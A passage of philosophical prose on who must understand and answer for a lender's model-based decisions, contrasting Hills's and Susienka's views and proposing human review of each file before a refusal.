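These views also differ on who must do the judging. An institution can secure good outcomes by measuring and correcting its errors, even if no individual judges each case. It is less clear who must understand the reasons behind its decisions. Hospitals rely on pharmacologists to know why a drug works and do not expect every nurse to know. By analogy, a lender might need only a few people who understand its moral reasons and have the power to change its model. Hills would reply that an underwriter who acts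 on those reasons without understanding them still lacks something, however well the lender performs.

A relationship needs an individual on the other side. Members of a committee can approve a policy on carers and answer for it in public, but Susienka would say that they have not yet borne the weight of deciding about Joan. Susienka could accept a lender that used its model for routine approvals, as long as somebody with enough time and the authority to approve the loan read each file before a refusal.
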